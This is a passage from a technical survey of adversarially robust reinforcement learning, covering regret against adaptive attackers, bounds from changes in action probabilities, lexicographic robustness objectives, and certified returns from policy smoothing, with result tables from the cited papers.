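The regret bound guarantees less than this when attacks change, because it compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole run. If the car is under attack in half its episodes, the bold policy averages 70, so low regret guarantees only about 70, while an agent that always switched policies at the right moment would average 75.

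Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't wait until after a crash to adapt. In 2024 they compared PROTECTED, both without adaptation and with ten episodes of it, to their own two defences under the PA-AD attack.

| Task | RAD | A3B | PROTECTED, no adaptation | PROTECTED, ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,403 | 2,580 | 2,210 | 3,221 |
| Walker2d | 3,864 | 4,931 | 4,480 | 5,520 |
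| HalfCheetah | 4,233 | 4,478 | 2,331 | 4,522 |
| Ant | 2,756 | 3,205 | 3,103 | 4,186 |

A3B is the better choice if the first episode has to go well, but PROTECTED overtakes it within ten episodes in every task, though only barely in HalfCheetah. The theory doesn't explain such fast adaptation, since after ten episodes the bound is still larger than the highest possible return. The paper's tables also give different values for some of PROTECTED's returns under other attacks.

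### Attackers that respond to the choice

An attacker that knows how the agent learns can delay its attack. Suppose it leaves the car alone for 800 episodes and then attacks in every episode. When the attacks begin, the bold policy is ahead by about 40 × 800 = 32,000 in total reward. The cautious policy gains only 10 per attacked episode, so it needs about 3,200 episodes to catch up. Until then the agent mostly keeps choosing the bold policy and earns 40 per episode instead of 50. Its regret stays low throughout, because the bold policy is still the best single choice for the run as a whole.

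Liu and colleagues also consider an attacker that knows the set of policies and commits to one attack. The agent will eventually find the best policy in the set against any fixed attack, so the attacker should choose the attack that makes this best policy's return lowest. However, their attackers have no memory within an episode. An attacker with memory could recognise which policy the agent has drawn, as with GRAD, and limit the agent's return to little more than the highest worst-case value of any single policy in the set.

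Ordinary regret can also leave out what a different policy would have earned by changing the attacker's behaviour. Suppose the attacker strikes in any episode that follows a cautious one, but not in one that follows a bold one. An agent that is always cautious earns 50 per episode. If it was attacked every time, its regret is zero, because the bold policy would have earned only 40 per episode against the same attacks. But an agent that was always bold would have earned 100 in every episode after the first.

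"Policy regret" corrects this by comparing the agent with the best fixed policy under the attacks that policy would have provoked. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies this measure for agents with incomplete information. On test problems designed to be hard, total policy regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrank. In another test, which used real images of handwritten digits, the learner chose among six fixed classification rules while an opponent adjusted which digits it saw. The learner was penalized whenever it had recently changed rules.

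Choosing policies online in this way also depends on the agent learning its true return after each episode. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, analyse repeated choices where an attacker sees which option the learner picked and then falsifies the reward it observes. If the falsifications add up to at most C and the learner knows C, one of their algorithms limits the extra regret to the order of K × C, where K is the number of options. With a fixed attack on the car's observations, falsifying the returns as well could therefore add more regret as the set of policies grows.

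Attackers that adapt their falsified rewards to the learner do more damage than those that don't. In one set of tests in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), a learner trained against non-adaptive attackers had a total regret of about 14 against non-adaptive attackers and 40 to 45 against adaptive ones. A learner trained against adaptive attackers had a total regret of about 20 against non-adaptive attackers and about 22 against adaptive ones.

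## Bounding the loss instead of optimising the worst case

If a worst-case optimal policy doesn't exist or can't be computed, a designer can instead look for a policy that works well when the observations are true and provably loses little when an adversary falsifies them. Such a guarantee may hold from every starting state even in an SA-MDP that has no state-robust optimal policy, because it compares the policy's value under attack only with the same policy's value without an attack.

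### A bound from the change in action probabilities

False reports can only do harm by changing what the agent does. If a policy acts almost the same way on every report in B(s), the adversary has little influence. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a bound in Theorem 5 of their 2020 paper. For a memoryless policy π, let V(s; π) be its value with true reports. Then for every state s,

V(s; π) − W(s; π) ≤ αd, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|.

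Here max|R| is the largest absolute reward, and d is the largest change in action probabilities that any permitted false report can cause in any state. The change is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. If a car turns left with probability 0.7 on the true report and 0.6 on a false one, and otherwise turns right, the distance is 0.1.

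With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. No policy can lose more than 100, because no return exceeds 100. The bound is therefore uninformative once d reaches about 0.005.

A better proof could not tighten this bound much. Suppose the right action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a single wrong action leads to a state with no further reward. An agent that always acts correctly on true reports earns a return of 100. If false reports make it choose wrongly with probability 0.005 at each step, its return falls to about 67. The agent has therefore lost a third of its return at the point where the bound stops being informative. The constant is large because the adversary gets a new chance at every step, and one mistake can spoil all later rewards.

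The printed constant is also slightly too small when rewards can be negative. Suppose the wrong action in this example gives a reward of −1 and leads to a place that gives −1 at every later step. With d = 0.00005 the agent loses 0.995, but the theorem's bound is 0.990. The proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term, and restoring it gives α = 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 here. The original bound is valid when rewards are between 0 and 1.

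Deterministic policies do worst under this bound, because d is 0 if no permitted report ever changes the action and 1 otherwise. Randomising allows values in between, but it can make the agent act worse. Suppose a car should go left at one end of a long street and right at the other, and its receiver can be wrong by one block. The probability of going left must fall from 1 to 0 along the street, so keeping the change between neighbouring blocks below 0.005 takes about 200 blocks. In the middle of that stretch, the car wanders back and forth almost at random.

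As with regret against a policy's own return, a small loss doesn't make a policy good. In the three-state process, the policy that always stays has d = 0 but earns nothing from S₁. The bound is useful only for a policy whose ordinary return is high.

### From the bound to a training penalty

Zhang and colleagues used the theorem to justify adding a penalty to ordinary training. The penalty discourages the policy from changing its action between a state and the worst report in B(s). Its form depends on how the agent chooses actions.

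- SA-PPO is for policies that draw a continuous action from a normal distribution around a mean. The penalty is half the squared shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations.
- SA-DDPG is for policies that output a single continuous action. Two slightly different actions would count as entirely different distributions, so the theory adds a little random noise to each action, which makes the distance proportional to the gap between the actions. The penalty uses this gap.
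- SA-DQN is for agents that pick the action with the highest estimated value. The penalty compares the estimates at the false report and falls as the lead of the originally preferred action grows, until the lead reaches a small margin.

The theorem doesn't give the trained policy a useful guarantee. The bound depends on the largest change over all states, whereas the penalty adds up the changes over states that the agent visited in training. The bound is also useful only if the changes are tiny. For a policy with one normally distributed action, d stays below 0.005 only if a false report shifts the mean by less than about 1.3 per cent of the standard deviation.

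Training must also account for the worst report for each state. As with CAR-DQN, one version searches for that report, and another, here called convex relaxation, computes a bound that holds for every report in B(s). For the robots, the search adds noise to its gradient steps because it starts at the true state, where the gradient is zero, and would otherwise not move.

### The original results and later tests

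The 2020 experiments compared SA-PPO with ordinary PPO on simulated robots under five attacks. The strongest attacks used a separately trained value estimate, a search for the falsified observation that changed the action most, or both. This table gives mean returns over 50 episodes for the version of SA-PPO that searches with noisy gradients.

| Task | PPO, no attack | PPO, worst attack | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, worst attack |
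|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Under attack, SA-PPO lost only 8 per cent of its return in Humanoid, but about half in Walker2d and 60 per cent in Hopper. Its returns without an attack were no lower than those of ordinary PPO. A PPO agent that trained under attack for half its steps, without the penalty, had a return of only 174 in Hopper even when it was not attacked.

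On Atari games, the adversary could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range. Zhang and colleagues also computed the share of frames in which no permitted change could alter the agent's action.

| Game | SA-DQN with search, under attack | SA-DQN with relaxation, under attack | Frames with a guaranteed action (relaxation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 30.0 | 100% |
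| BankHeist | 1,006 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 20,402 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

When every frame of an episode has a guaranteed action, the adversary can't change the episode, so the return is certain. If even one frame lacks a guarantee, the return is no longer certain, because a different action there could lead to screens that the check never covered. The version that searches for the worst report had no guaranteed frames in any game, even in Pong, where the attack did no damage. In Freeway, robustness lowered the guaranteed agent's unattacked score to 30, compared with the ordinary agent's 34.

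The five attacks on robots did not include an adversary trained to plan over a whole episode. The 2021 tests included one, and the penalty alone still made feed-forward agents far more robust in Ant and HalfCheetah. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested SA-DQN on Atari and got almost the same scores under attack as the original paper reported.

### Ordinary return first, robustness second

With a penalty, the designer must guess how much a given weight will reduce ordinary return. In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022), since retitled *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues let the designer limit this loss in advance. The policy's return with unfalsified observations must be within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. Among the policies that meet this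 condition, the method looks for the most robust one. "Lexicographic" refers to this strict order of priorities, as in a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter before their second.

This approach measures robustness by how much return the policy loses when random noise replaces the true state with another in the agent's observations, according to fixed probabilities. A policy that ignores its observations loses nothing and therefore counts as maximally robust, so the condition on ordinary return has to come first.

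We can illustrate the effect of the tolerance with the car that has a bold and a cautious policy, if we treat the attack as a fixed disturbance and also let the car stay in the depot and earn 0.

| Tolerance | Choice with the smallest loss | True reports | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always bold | 100 | 40 |
| 20 | bold on half of days, otherwise cautious | 80 | 45 |
| 40 | always cautious | 60 | 50 |
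| 70 | cautious on half of days, otherwise in the depot | 30 | 25 |

As the tolerance rises to 40, the car's ordinary return falls and its return under attack rises. Above 40, both fall, because the second objective rewards a small difference between the two returns rather than a high return under attack. A designer who sets the tolerance too high may therefore get a policy that performs worse both with and without an attack.

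Lexicographically Robust Policy Gradient (LRPG) adds a second objective to an existing learning algorithm, penalising differences between the policy's action probabilities in the true state and their average under artificial noise. A multiplier gives more weight to ordinary return whenever that return drops below the permitted level. LRPG builds on *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), which proves that algorithms of this kind converge to policies that respect the order of priorities.

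Theorem 2 of Jarne Ornia and colleagues carries this over to robustness. If the underlying algorithm converges to the best ordinary return, LRPG converges to a policy within the tolerance that has the smallest penalty. If the algorithm finds only a local optimum, the tolerance applies to that optimum. (The theorem prints the condition on return the wrong way round, so that every policy would satisfy it, but the problem statement in the same paper has it right.)

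The guarantee covers ordinary return and the penalty, but doesn't limit the return lost under attack. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the SA-MDP as a special case of their model, in which the noise always produces the same false observation for each state. This is true for one fixed adversary, but the worst adversary changes with the policy, which their definition of robustness doesn't account for.

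The experiments used small grid worlds where the agent must avoid lava or moving obstacles and earns a reward of about 1 for success. The figures below are medians of ten training runs under uniform random noise.

| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | LRPG with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| LavaCrossing | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Without noise, LRPG scored within 0.02 of ordinary PPO in all three tasks. It led by a large margin under noise partly because this version had trained with the same noise. An LRPG agent that trained with normally distributed noise scored 0.61 in DynamicObstacles instead of 0.77, though it still beat SA-PPO. None of the tests used an adversary that chose its reports to do harm.

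### A guaranteed return from added noise

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues thought it impossible to certify the return itself for most reinforcement-learning tasks. Kumar, Levine and Feizi found a way to do so in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021). At each step, their agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the observation it receives, then acts on the result. The noise makes the adversary's small shift hard to detect.

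The adversary has a budget u for the whole episode, meaning that the squared sizes of its shifts can add up to at most u². It can spread this budget evenly or save it for the steps that matter most. It can base each shift on the current state and everything that happened earlier, including the noise the agent drew, but it doesn't know the current noise in advance.

Suppose that, without an attack, the agent wins with probability at least p. Theorem 1 guarantees that under any such attack it wins with probability at least

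Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − u/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An agent that wins 95 per cent of the time is certain to win at least 74 per cent when u = σ, 36 per cent when u = 2σ and 9 per cent when u = 3σ.

If the adversary had to fix all its shifts in advance, this would be a standard result about moving a normal distribution. An adversary that reacts to earlier noise produces a more complicated distribution, so Kumar and colleagues needed a new proof:

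1. For any adversary that randomises, some deterministic adversary makes a win at least as unlikely.
2. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so in the worst conceivable game only the size of a shift matters. Spending the remaining budget at one step is then as harmful as spreading it over that step and the next.
3. Repeating this from the end of the episode to the beginning leaves an adversary that spends everything on one coordinate of the first observation.
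4. That adversary moves a single normal distribution by u, and the formula gives the largest resulting fall in the probability of winning.

The proof doesn't require the process to be Markov, so it also covers agents with memory. No one can improve the formula without knowing more about the game, because in a one-step game where the agent wins if its noisy observation is below a threshold, an adversary can push its probability of winning down to exactly the guaranteed level.

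For games with more than two outcomes, the same formula applies to the probability of earning at least each possible return. Suppose an agent earns 0, 100 or 200 per episode. It earns at least 100 in 95 per cent of episodes and 200 in 80 per cent, so its average is 175. With u = σ/2, the two probabilities stay at or above 87.4 and 63.4 per cent, which guarantees an average of at least about 151.

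### What the guarantee costs

The exact probabilities without an attack are unknown, so Kumar and colleagues estimated them from 10,000 episodes per task and give their certificates with 95 per cent confidence. Based on the times they report, the estimation takes over an hour for one round of Pong and 11 to 13 hours for a full game. The agent must also play with noisy observations even when nobody is attacking.

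Kumar and colleagues ran tests on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, Freeway and a single round of Pong. For the pole and for Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than guaranteed, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the guarantees were too low or their attack was too weak.

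The guarantee was useless for a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 points. The formula has to cover games in which one disturbance affects all later rewards. In Pong, each round has little effect on the next, so an adversary must attack many rounds separately to lower the average score, but the formula does not account for this.

The budget is also poorly suited to the SA-MDP, where the adversary can use all of B(s) at every step. An adversary that shifts each observation by the maximum distance l for n steps needs a total budget of l√n. With l = 0.1σ, an agent that wins 95 per cent of the time without an attack is guaranteed to win at least 74 per cent of the time when the attack lasts 100 steps, and at least 6 per cent when it lasts 1,000.

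The Atari attack that changes every pixel by 1/255 is small at each step, but over 100 steps it uses a budget of about 3.3 on 84 × 84-pixel images. An agent that normally wins 95 per cent of the time would need noise with a standard deviation of 2 to guarantee it even a 50 per cent chance of winning. Brightness runs only from 0 to 1, so this noise would obscure the picture. SA-DQN's frame-by-frame guarantee covers that attack in Pong, but it fails as soon as one action might change, whereas the smoothing guarantee can still hold when some actions change.

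### Later certificates

Work since 2021 has mostly kept the added noise and the episode-wide budget and improved what the certificate measures. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a lower bound on the average return directly by optimisation, rather than assembling it from the probabilities of many separate returns. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* reports that the 2023 method also covers other ways of measuring the budget, such as the sum of the absolute shifts.

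In *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), the designer chooses a minimum average return, and a theorem gives an attack budget within which the agent will maintain it. For example, if an agent earns at least 100 in 95 per cent of episodes and never less than 0, its average stays above 50 for any budget up to 1.64σ, and above 80 for any budget up to 0.80σ. The method trains policies to make this budget as large as possible.

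An average can hide occasional disasters, so the 2026 work on risk-sensitive certificates replaces it with a measure that gives extra weight to low returns. For a random return X and a negative number θ, the measure is

(1/θ) log E[exp(θX)].

With θ = −0.01, an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth about 38, so a certain return of 45 is better, even though the gamble's average is 50. The experiments covered standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem. Policies trained to avoid risk generally received higher certificates than policies trained to maximise the average return, especially when the adversary's budget was large. This held even when the certificate was for the average return. Too much caution in training lowered the certificates again.

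Some certificates don't depend on estimating whole-episode returns under noise. According to the same paper, a 2022 framework called CROP can also list the ways an attack could change the agent's actions and take the lowest resulting return. This search can become very large, with about a million sequences to check if an attack could force either of two actions at each of 20 steps.

### How far a certified policy is from the best

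A certificate is a lower bound on the return of one policy. It lets a designer choose the policy with the highest guarantee among those already trained, but there may be a much better policy that nobody has trained. In the three-state process, Theorem 5 correctly gives the fair coin's loss as zero. Other policies have a higher guaranteed return from every state, but the coin's certificate doesn't identify them.

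Certificates can even rank policies in the wrong order, because they are looser for some policies than for others. If one policy has a certificate of 60 and a true worst-case value of 62, and another has a certificate of 50 and a true worst-case value of 80, a designer who chooses by certificate will pick the worse policy.

Measuring how far a policy is from the best one also requires an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. The exact solver of Kaplowitz and colleagues computes one, but only for small problems. The best return with true reports is always an upper bound too, though it may be far too high. In the three-state process it is 100, although no policy can guarantee more than 66.7 from every start. In Pong this bound is enough, because SA-DQN scored the maximum of 21 with a guaranteed action in every frame, so no other policy could have done better in those episodes.
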